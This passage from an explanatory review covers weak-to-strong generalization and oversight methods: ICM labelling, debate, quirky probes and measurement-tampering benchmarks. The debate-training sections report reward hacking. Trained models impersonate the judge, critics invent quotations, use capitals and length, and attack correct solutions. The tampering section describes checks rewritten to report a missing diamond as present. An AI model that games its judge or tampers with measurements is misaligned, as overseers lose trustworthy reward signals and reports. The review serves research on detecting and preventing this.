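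### Results on standard tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, which they turned into claims to mark true or false. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception. GSM8K contains proposed solutions to school math problems. Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a user, and the task is to judge which is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two. Each task had between 2,000 and 2,600 unlabelled training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

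| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without examples | about 60 | about 48 | about 50 |
| CCS, with the best layer for each task | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Finetuning on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Finetuning on ICM labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Finetuning on the benchmark's own labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | 65.5 |

For TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the benchmark's labels are correct answers, so ICM came within about a point of the strong ceiling on both. For Alpaca, each training label is one person's preference, while each test label is the majority view of four people. This is why ICM predicted the majority slightly better than a model trained on individual raters' preferences.

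These results were so close to those from training on correct answers that the team suspected the answers had leaked into the experiment. They reran it on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one team member independently replicated the findings with different code.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels in the prompt. In weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, students learn more from labels with random errors than from labels with systematic errors. The difference probably arises because ICM's errors fall on claims the model would have got wrong anyway, whereas random errors mislabel claims it would have got right. A prompt also holds few examples (160 for Alpaca), so random errors have less chance to average out than they would in finetuning on thousands.

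In a fourth task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose which was more likely to be the man's. Five hired annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs. ICM reached 79.7%, versus 80.5% with correct labels, and did much better than prompting with the annotators' labels. Of the four tasks, Wen and colleagues describe the models as strongly superhuman only on this one.

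### Training an assistant without human labels

To test the method at a larger scale, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labelled 6,000 of them with ICM, trained a reward model on those to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on high-quality human labels.

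The team then used each reward model to train a chat assistant. The unsupervised assistant won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one, as judged by the reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants performed much worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

The original search needs all the labelled examples in one prompt, which is impractical when each example is a long conversation. The revised paper describes a variant that divides the examples into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of the other groups and then relabels that group. Among logically connected claims, the algorithm keeps the most confident label and changes the others to agree with it. In the first round, no copy has trained on the examples it relabels, so it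 can't repeat memorized labels. At the end of each round, however, the model trains on all the new labels, and the next round's copies start from that model. Later rounds therefore come closer to having a student relabel its own training data, which made students worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

On RewardBench, reward models trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons scored 0.69 on average when based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 when based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Both did better than the same models trained on 512 human labels. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead with Haiku but behind with Sonnet, mostly because of two difficult parts of the test, on chat and mathematics. The Sonnet model trained on human labels scored 0.66 on those parts, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

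ICM lost its advantage over human labels with the stronger of the two models. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method can only bring out abilities a model already has, while a model can learn new ones from good labels. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the task, because models will have less to learn from those labels. The Claude experiments don't test that prediction, because the human labels were good.

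### Preferences the model cannot guess

ICM can only find a concept that is salient to the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the pretrained model does not associate good poems with the sun.

The same limitation protects the method from some supervisor errors. If one annotator preferred replies that mention the sun, ICM would not learn that habit either. But it can't tell a bias from a preference that the developers want the model to have. In the forum post announcing the method, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that people still have to provide a task description or a set of principles, because the algorithm gives them little control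 over how the model will behave.

### Repeated few-shot labelling

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which asks which ingredients of ICM are responsible for its accuracy. They built simpler methods that leave out the explicit search for mutually predictable labels. The best combined two ingredients, bootstrapping and consistency:

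1. Ask the pretrained model about a random subset of the claims, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Make the answers consistent. Among solutions to the same math problem, for instance, mark the one with the highest score true, along with any that reach the same result, and mark the rest false.
3. Put eight of these answers in the prompt as examples, half of them true and half false, and use it to label another subset.
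4. Repeat with more examples, then use the resulting labels for finetuning or for a long final prompt.

They measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model and the same model with correct labels.

| Method | Labels used in the prompt | Labels used for finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated few-shot labelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

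The first row is surprising because random labels contain no information about which claims are true. The examples still show the model what kind of question it has to answer and in what format. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a percentage point of the result with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct labels.

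Using only the most confident answers as examples made little difference after several rounds, so the order in which ICM labels easy and hard claims probably isn't essential. Mutual predictability is harder to rule out. Repeated labelling increases it indirectly, because each new label is the one the model finds most likely given the earlier ones. A researcher who mentored the follow-up team wrote beneath Anthropic's announcement that the results had made them more sceptical that mutual predictability is what makes ICM work.

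Repeated few-shot labelling also takes far less compute than ICM, which runs the model once for every label in the set each time it computes a score. Labelling 256 examples therefore takes about 33,000 runs even if the search considers each example only once. Wen and colleagues report an average of two to four steps per example. This took Shrivastava and colleagues hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end processors. Their own method labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

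They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems. Someone without correct labels could not know when to stop the search. The original prompts also ended with a stray space that seems to have reduced the models' accuracy, which may have lowered the published figures for ICM.

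The simple methods did well only with small training sets. Finetuning on correct labels was about 10 percentage points more accurate with about 30,000 examples than with 2,000. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which would make it easier for elicitation methods to match finetuning on correct labels when the sets are small. They did not run ICM on the larger sets.

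The follow-up's most damaging finding is that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels. The rule requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if the benchmark marks both correct or both incorrect, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, the dataset has four wrong answers, including London and Rome, to a question about the largest European city that isn't a national capital. The rule links the four, so a model that is sure London is wrong will also mark the others wrong. Removing the label column from the data, as Wen and colleagues did, would not fix this if the links remained. Some of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leak, though the follow-up doesn't establish how much.

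### Moral judgements

Moral questions are a natural application for ICM because people disagree about them and good labels are scarce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using samples from two collections of crowdsourced moral judgements. Norm Bank contains everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and ETHICS contains short scenarios sorted by moral framework.

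On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, roughly matching or beating finetuning on human labels. On ETHICS, gains varied by ethical framework. Mistral, the smallest model, went from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant. Models finetuned on human labels did better than ICM on ETHICS, but finetuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

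The reference labels in both collections are what ordinary people judged to be right. Norm Bank is meant to record participants' views, not to set a standard of conduct, and the ETHICS annotators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A high score therefore means agreement with common opinion, which may be a reasonable target for everyday manners. It also shows that common opinion is coherent and salient enough for ICM to find. If a widespread moral view is mistaken, nothing in ICM steers the labels away from it.

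Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 identities, such as "poor people should have the right to own property". Pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, commercially trained chat versions in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. But affirming is always scored as correct, and a search for mutually predictable labels tends to give every claim the same label. Part of the improvement could come from this tendency rather than from moral knowledge. Adding an equal number of statements that deny the same rights would separate the two explanations.

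### Which errors the benchmarks would reveal

ICM doesn't use a supervisor's labels, but the model already has an idea from pretraining of what people would say. Some human beliefs are salient and consistent but wrong, so Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect techniques like ICM to elicit superhuman knowledge from very capable models.

When truth and common opinion are equally coherent, the outcome depends on where the search starts and how the prompt describes the task. A commenter replicating the method found that words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts had a large influence. Early labels matter because later ones build on them. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only moderately. This is encouraging because many wrong answers in that benchmark are popular misconceptions,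 so the initial labels partly resembled popular belief. But the leak in the consistency rule may have helped the search recover.

Whether a benchmark can expose a labelling that follows common opinion depends on its answer key:

| Benchmark | Would following common opinion lower the score? |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Hardly, because there is no popular wrong answer to most school math problems |
| TruthfulQA | Yes, but the right answers are well documented and the consistency rule leaks some of them |
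| Alpaca, Norm Bank, ETHICS | No, because people's judgements are the answer key |
| Authors of blog posts | Yes, if other people guess about as badly as the five annotators |

The blog-post task comes closest to the situation that matters, since the model was much more accurate than the human annotators. But the annotators' low accuracy doesn't show that they made the same mistakes. If their guesses were mostly noise, ICM had no common opinion to follow. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the task is easier than the original paper suggests, because the pretrained model already got about 75% without any examples.

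Benchmarks like these also tend to have balanced answers and no feature more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets. They used repeated few-shot labelling in place of ICM and found that most methods lost accuracy when a misleading feature was salient enough. In a real application, such a failure could go unnoticed because there would be no correct answers to check against.

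The blog-post data could support a more direct test. Wen and colleagues collected five human judgements for each pair, so they could check ICM's labels on the pairs that most annotators got wrong. If ICM is about as accurate on those pairs as on the rest, its labels don't depend on readers' impressions. If its accuracy there falls well below 50%, the coherent idea it has found is closer to readers' impressions than to the facts. A hundred test pairs would probably be too few, but collecting more judgements would cost little, and the bloggers' recorded genders provide correct labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

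## Supervisor labels improved by debate

Debate is meant to correct the supervisor's labels before the strong model is trained on them. Copies of the strong model argue both sides of a question, and the supervisor reads the arguments and then labels the example. This is a form of scalable oversight, the use of AI to improve a weak supervisor's judgements. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that honest arguments would usually win.

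Debate leaves the training of the student unchanged, so the result depends on which mistakes the debates remove.

### Training the supervisor to read arguments

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters as supervisor and student. They used up to 20,000 examples per task, each a question with a proposed answer, and split them into two halves. Their method works as follows:

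1. Two copies of the pretrained strong model debate each example for three turns. One argues that the answer is correct. The other argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the first argument. The first then replies.
2. The weak model trains on the first half of the examples, with correct labels. It sees the transcript of the debate along with each question, so it can learn which arguments tend to go with right answers.
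3. Four weak models train in this way, each on transcripts from a different run of the debates. This should help because the transcripts are long and a small model may misread any one of them.
4. The four models label the second half, and the average of their probabilities becomes the label.
5. The strong model trains on these labels.

A debate may add little, as the paper's sample debate shows. The question is what people use to lift large masses of scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The second debater claims that electromagnets can hold heavy objects but not lift them. The first replies that this objection is flawed because they do lift magnetic materials. A judge who didn't already know the answer would learn almost nothing from this exchange.

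Lang and colleagues used three question-answering tasks (SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA) and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows accuracy in percent, with PGR in brackets.

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Naive finetuning | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
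| Confidence loss | 91.4 (0.41) | 88.2 (0.56) | 87.9 (0.17) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Debate with four weak models | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

Debate did best on every task, but the supervisor and ceiling are only 2 to 4 points apart, so small differences in accuracy produce large differences in PGR. The biggest gain over naive finetuning is 1.1 points, and the results include no measure of random variation. On a test of 2,000 questions, a score of 92% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. On Anthropic-HH, even the ceiling is close to chance if the two classes are balanced, so the PGR of 0.70 there is probably meaningless.

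Unlike before, PGR here is also measured from the weak model's accuracy without debate, so it combines the improvement in the labels with the student's improvement over those labels. Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the four assisted models were. If those models were right on 92% of SciQ questions, the student would have recovered 0.6 of the remaining 1.4 points, for a PGR of 0.43, about the same as naive finetuning achieved from the original labels.

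### How much of the gain comes from debating

The team also replaced parts of the method. In consultancy, a single copy of the strong model argues for a randomly chosen side. In market-making, it argues against whatever answer the weak supervisor favours. The table gives PGR and leaves out the Anthropic-HH dataset.

| Help for the supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
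| Consultancy | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Market-making | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Debate, one weak model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Debate, four weak models reading the same transcripts | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Debate, four weak models reading different transcripts | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

With a single weak model, debate hardly improved on naive finetuning. Most of the gain came from averaging over several different debates. Lang and colleagues don't say whether the consultancy and market-making arguments also went to four weak models. If they went to one, the fair comparison is with the fourth row, and much of debate's advantage disappears. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

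Four weak models did noticeably better than three, and adding a fifth or sixth changed little. Debates longer than three turns made the students worse, apparently because the 14-billion-parameter model could not follow long transcripts.

An earlier attempt with SciQ had failed. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model as the supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter model as both student and debater. It compared debate with a simpler form of help, in which the strong model wrote a passage of background knowledge about the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

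| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| One round of debate | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |

In Sang and colleagues' experiment, debate made the supervisor slightly worse. In one example, the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry when it saw the question alone, but accepted it after reading arguments for both sides. The researchers suggest that the long context confused such a small model, that the debaters followed instructions poorly, and that debate may not suit questions with definite factual answers. Their supervisor had also never been trained on debates, whereas Lang and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of transcripts with correct labels. For human supervisors, the equivalent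 would be practice on debates about questions with known answers.

Sang and colleagues also combined weak supervisors without debate. They trained 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on different samples of the data and combined their predictions by voting. This raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The three students, from smallest to largest, gained 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points. Combining different layers of a medium-sized GPT-2 gave a better supervisor than combining copies of it (71.9% against 71.4%), but worse students. Like other ways of combining supervisors, voting can't remove a bias that all the supervisors share.

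### When arguments help a weaker judge

The best-known evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two strong models argue for different answers. Weaker models that judged the debates were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extends this to debaters trained against copies of themselves. They debate questions about a story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote.

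Labels for weak-to-strong training are a harder case than quotations, which a judge can easily use, because the supervisor can usually see the whole question but lacks the ability to answer it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this case with programming problems and abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

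They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
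| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no difference.

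Debate mainly helped the judges reject wrong answers. Most judges had been too ready to accept whatever the proposer wrote, and an independent critic reduced this systematic error. This is the most encouraging result for the supervisor who judges answers by their tone, provided the supervisor checks the critic's objection.

People may not check a model's answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult two-choice questions and a chat model to consult. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Longer debates might do better. In the main experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them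 even when the answers were wrong.

The difficulty is greatest where people know least. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses conversations in which language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people were unsure. False arguments were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth, but about 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

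### The thousand claims after a debate

Suppose the supervisor in the example reads a debate about every claim, which corrects 100 of the 200 errors and adds no new ones. The labels are now 90% accurate, and what the student learns from them depends on which errors remain.

The corrections might follow a pattern in which half of the misleading claims involve a quantity, so a debater can point to a calculation that the supervisor can check. The other half are about history, and the supervisor still judges those by tone. A student that judges hard historical claims by tone and everything else correctly will match all 1,000 labels, while a truthful student will match 900. Copying the supervisor still fits the labels best, but its advantage has halved.

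That student would score 90% on new claims. Although it only copied the assisted supervisor, its PGR would be 0.5 if measured from the unassisted supervisor, as in Lang and colleagues' results, and 0 if measured from the assisted one. A rise in PGR from debate is therefore not evidence that the student has stopped imitating its supervisor.

The result is better if nothing about the claims indicates which errors debate corrected. If debate corrects $c$ of the 200 errors, truthful answers match $800 + c$ labels, and going by tone on every hard claim matches $1000 - c$. Truthful answers therefore fit better once $c$ exceeds 100. The student could then treat the remaining errors as noise and answer every claim correctly, so debate doesn't need to correct every mistake.

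It is hard to know which case is more realistic. The student comes from the same pretrained model as the debaters, so it may be good at predicting which claims they can argue convincingly. That would make the corrections easy to learn. Using several debates per claim could help. If the supervisor gets a claim right after some debates and wrong after others, the average label will be near 50%, which only weakly favors either answer. The confidence loss and the filters, which fail when the supervisor is always sure, would then have some uncertainty to use. A supervisor who judges by tone after every debate would still give a confident wrong label.

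### Debaters who exploit the judge's bias

Lang and colleagues' debaters were pretrained models that followed a prompt. They were not trained to win, so they had no opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses. The supervisors had trained on correct labels and were given no bias, so their errors came from limited ability. Sang and colleagues' debaters also only followed prompts. Their supervisor had no training on the task, but it was not given a bias either. Neither experiment therefore tests whether debate helps when the supervisor has a strong, simple bias, such as trusting an expert tone.

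*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a strong model on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without debate, the strong model learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the opponent. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

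They then added a critic, played by the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering about 45% of the gap, but their baseline is training without a critic, not the judge's own ability, so the figure is not comparable with the PGRs above.

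The critic also exploited the judge's biases. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict how well a critic can explain a subtle mistake. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

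*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern with a smaller judge. The critic learned to denounce every solution in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Sometimes the critic agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy still rose. Reinforcement learning can still work with a harsh judge as long as better solutions get relatively higher rewards, but a student finetuned on the judge's labels will learn to call correct solutions incorrect.

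Optimizing the critic may not be necessary. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* simulates training by generating many solutions and favouring the ones the judge rates highest. This lowered accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference, so a critic that only follows a prompt might provide most of the benefit with less risk of manipulation. The main analysis covered only 28 questions.

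In the thousand claims, a trained debater would soon learn that an expert tone wins. If both sides learned this equally well, tone might stop favouring either side, and the supervisor would have to rely on something else. But the side defending an expert-sounding claim starts with an advantage, and the other side might win only by sounding even more authoritative, whether or not it was right. Training both debaters could therefore weaken or strengthen the supervisor's bias.

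*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate rule for human judges who make systematic errors. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a statement by breaking it down into questions that a person can answer. The other, Bob, may overrule the person's answers on a small share of possible questions, such as 5%. With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any 5% of questions, so she can't win with a false statement by relying on a few of the person's mistakes. But Bob might also defeat a true statement if all the evidence for it lies within 5% of the questions.

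The rule also depends on which questions the 5% is measured on. People may be wrong on only 5% of the questions they normally face, while the debaters steer almost every dispute towards that 5%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI-generated research, optimization will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If debate does this to labels, overall accuracy could rise while the remaining errors became more systematic. Researchers could check by training one student to predict the supervisor's errors from before debate and another to predict the errors from after it, then comparing how well each does on new questions.

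## Tests built with misleading features

When a small model acts as the weak supervisor, researchers don't choose its mistakes and can only estimate how easily a student could learn them. Some groups instead plant a misleading pattern. They know both the correct answer to each question and the wrong answer the pattern suggests, so they can tell a method that follows the pattern from one that only guesses.

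### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues finetuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character called Alice, and to make one kind of mistake when it named Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 31 + 25 = 56 and accepts 31 + 25 = 66. In another dataset, he judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones. Like the supervisor who judges hard claims by their tone, he relies on cues that a model can easily learn. The team wrote 12 such datasets and finetuned eight pretrained models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models with up to 12 billion parameters.

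They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts that named Alice. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. The same ambiguity arises for the reporter in the guarded vault. The two answers differ in prompts that name Bob, so the probe's behaviour on those prompts shows which one it learned.

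The probe had mostly learned the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this with a version of performance gap recovered (PGR) based on AUROC. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on Alice's prompts to predict correct answers. The best method, an ordinary classifier trained on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap.

The result depends on which layer the probe reads. Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. The team therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer that reaches 0.88. Developers could apply this rule without any examples of the model giving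 wrong answers.

A harder test more closely resembles supervising a more capable model. The team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On this test, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The unsupervised methods could also train on all the questions without labels, as their inventors intended.

| Probe | PGR, trained on Alice's easy questions | PGR, trained on all questions without labels |
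|---|---|---|
| Classifier on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
| Difference between average activations, on contrast pairs | 0.72 | – |
| Difference between average activations, on the question alone | 0.69 | – |
| Classifier on the question alone | 0.68 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The last column is discouraging for unsupervised probing, which is supposed to benefit from questions that nobody can label. Access to those questions made the unsupervised probes much worse. Their performance was more predictable, though. An unsupervised probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, whereas supervised probes that did equally well on the easy questions sometimes followed Bob on the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised probe that is just as predictable.

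The unsupervised probes were also sensitive to prompt wording. When the team finetuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions in ten or more different wordings, the PGR of CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while that of the best supervised method fell by only 0.04. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised the PGR of CCS to 0.52.

Developers may not need the right answer if they can detect that a model has stopped answering truthfully. To detect this, the team recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. With supervised probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. The detector did noticeably worse on the few datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it was not simply reacting to his name.

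Several features of this setup make the truth easier to find than it would be in practice. The models had trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question, under Alice's name, whereas a student trained only by a weak supervisor would not see such answers. Developers also knew which prompts were the truthful ones. The hard questions belonged to the same task as the easy ones, with larger numbers or less famous cities. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on harder factual tasks with every prompt template tested.

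Later work also suggests that a probe trained on ambiguous data like Alice's prompts can miss the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted in contexts where the model complies with a prescribed answer. Fitting a probe there cannot distinguish the truth from that answer, so the probe can fail even though another linear probe could still recover the truth. The quirky models show that a probe can find the truth when two explanations fit its training data equally well, but the data don't guarantee that it will.

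### Measurements that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) puts the mistakes in the labels, where a weak supervisor's mistakes also appear, whereas in quirky models the mistakes come from the model. Measurement tampering means interfering with the instruments that check whether a task has succeeded, so that they indicate success when the task has failed.

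One of their datasets represents the guarded vault as a list in short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in the list, then runs a few lines of code by a "protector" and a "robber". Three checks then test the shine, hardness and printed description of whatever is in the vault. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has rewritten the other two checks so that they always report a diamond. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

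The training data has two parts. In the trusted set, the programs use only simple actions that never produce false measurements. In the untrusted set, some measurements are wrong, and the model isn't told which ones. When all of an example's measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call it a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if the diamond is gone.

In the diamond dataset, 2,000 of the 25,000 training examples are fake positives. A model can match every label by predicting the measurements, but only 92% of them by predicting whether the diamond is present. The earlier example of a thousand claims has the same structure, with the 600 easy claims as the trusted set, but its supervisor is wrong more often.

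The score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. Both have the same label, so copying the labels gives no better than 0.5. For each dataset, Roger and colleagues compared their methods with a ceiling obtained by training on correct answers.

| Dataset | What the measurements are | Training examples | Fake positives | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | three checks on the vault | 25,000 | 8% | four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
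| Generated stories | what an auditor would find after an AI tries to earn a target profit | 3,825 | 13% | best technique beat the baselines, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | signs that a text met some condition before a model rewrote it | 5,313 | 2% | best technique beat the baselines, but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | whether a program passes its tests | 113,560 | 4.5% | no technique beat the simplest baselines |

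Roger and colleagues call the remaining gap on the diamond dataset small in their summary but large in their detailed results. The gain over the baselines on that dataset is clear.

Their most successful technique uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. Interfering with one measurement usually leaves the others intact, so a failed attempt produces measurements that disagree. This happens in 15% of the untrusted diamond examples. The technique trains a probe to tell those examples from trusted ones, then applies it to examples where every measurement is positive. Any that resemble failed attempts probably involve successful tampering.

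A weak supervisor could supply the same kind of evidence if developers had several people label each claim. Some expert-sounding falsehoods would fool only some of the labellers, and a probe that learned what sets those claims apart might recognize the ones that fooled everyone. This could work only if the labellers differ in how easily tone sways them. Roger and colleagues note that two of their datasets, text properties and function correctness, contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, and their techniques did worst on those two.

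Another technique trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look least like the trusted ones. A third technique removes from the activations the direction that best separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted set. The reasoning is that real and fake positives have the same measurements, so whatever separates them must lie in other directions.

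Probes trained only on easy, correctly labeled examples could do worse than chance. On the generated stories, probes trained only on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The trusted stories were short and simply written, and whatever distinguished success from failure in them indicated the opposite in more elaborate stories.

All the models were small, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The function-correctness task was also hard. A finetuned model predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of only about 0.8, so it may have lacked the knowledge to tell which programs were wrong. The datasets are also fixed, whereas an AI system trained against a detector could learn to avoid the signs the detector uses.

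### Features that are more prominent than the truth

Neither test bed covers unsupervised elicitation by prompting, and both use data designed around a single misleading feature. Canavan and colleagues (February 2026) tested a wider range of methods under three conditions they expect in real applications: a feature more salient than the truth, training data in which one answer is far more common than the other, and questions that have no correct answer.

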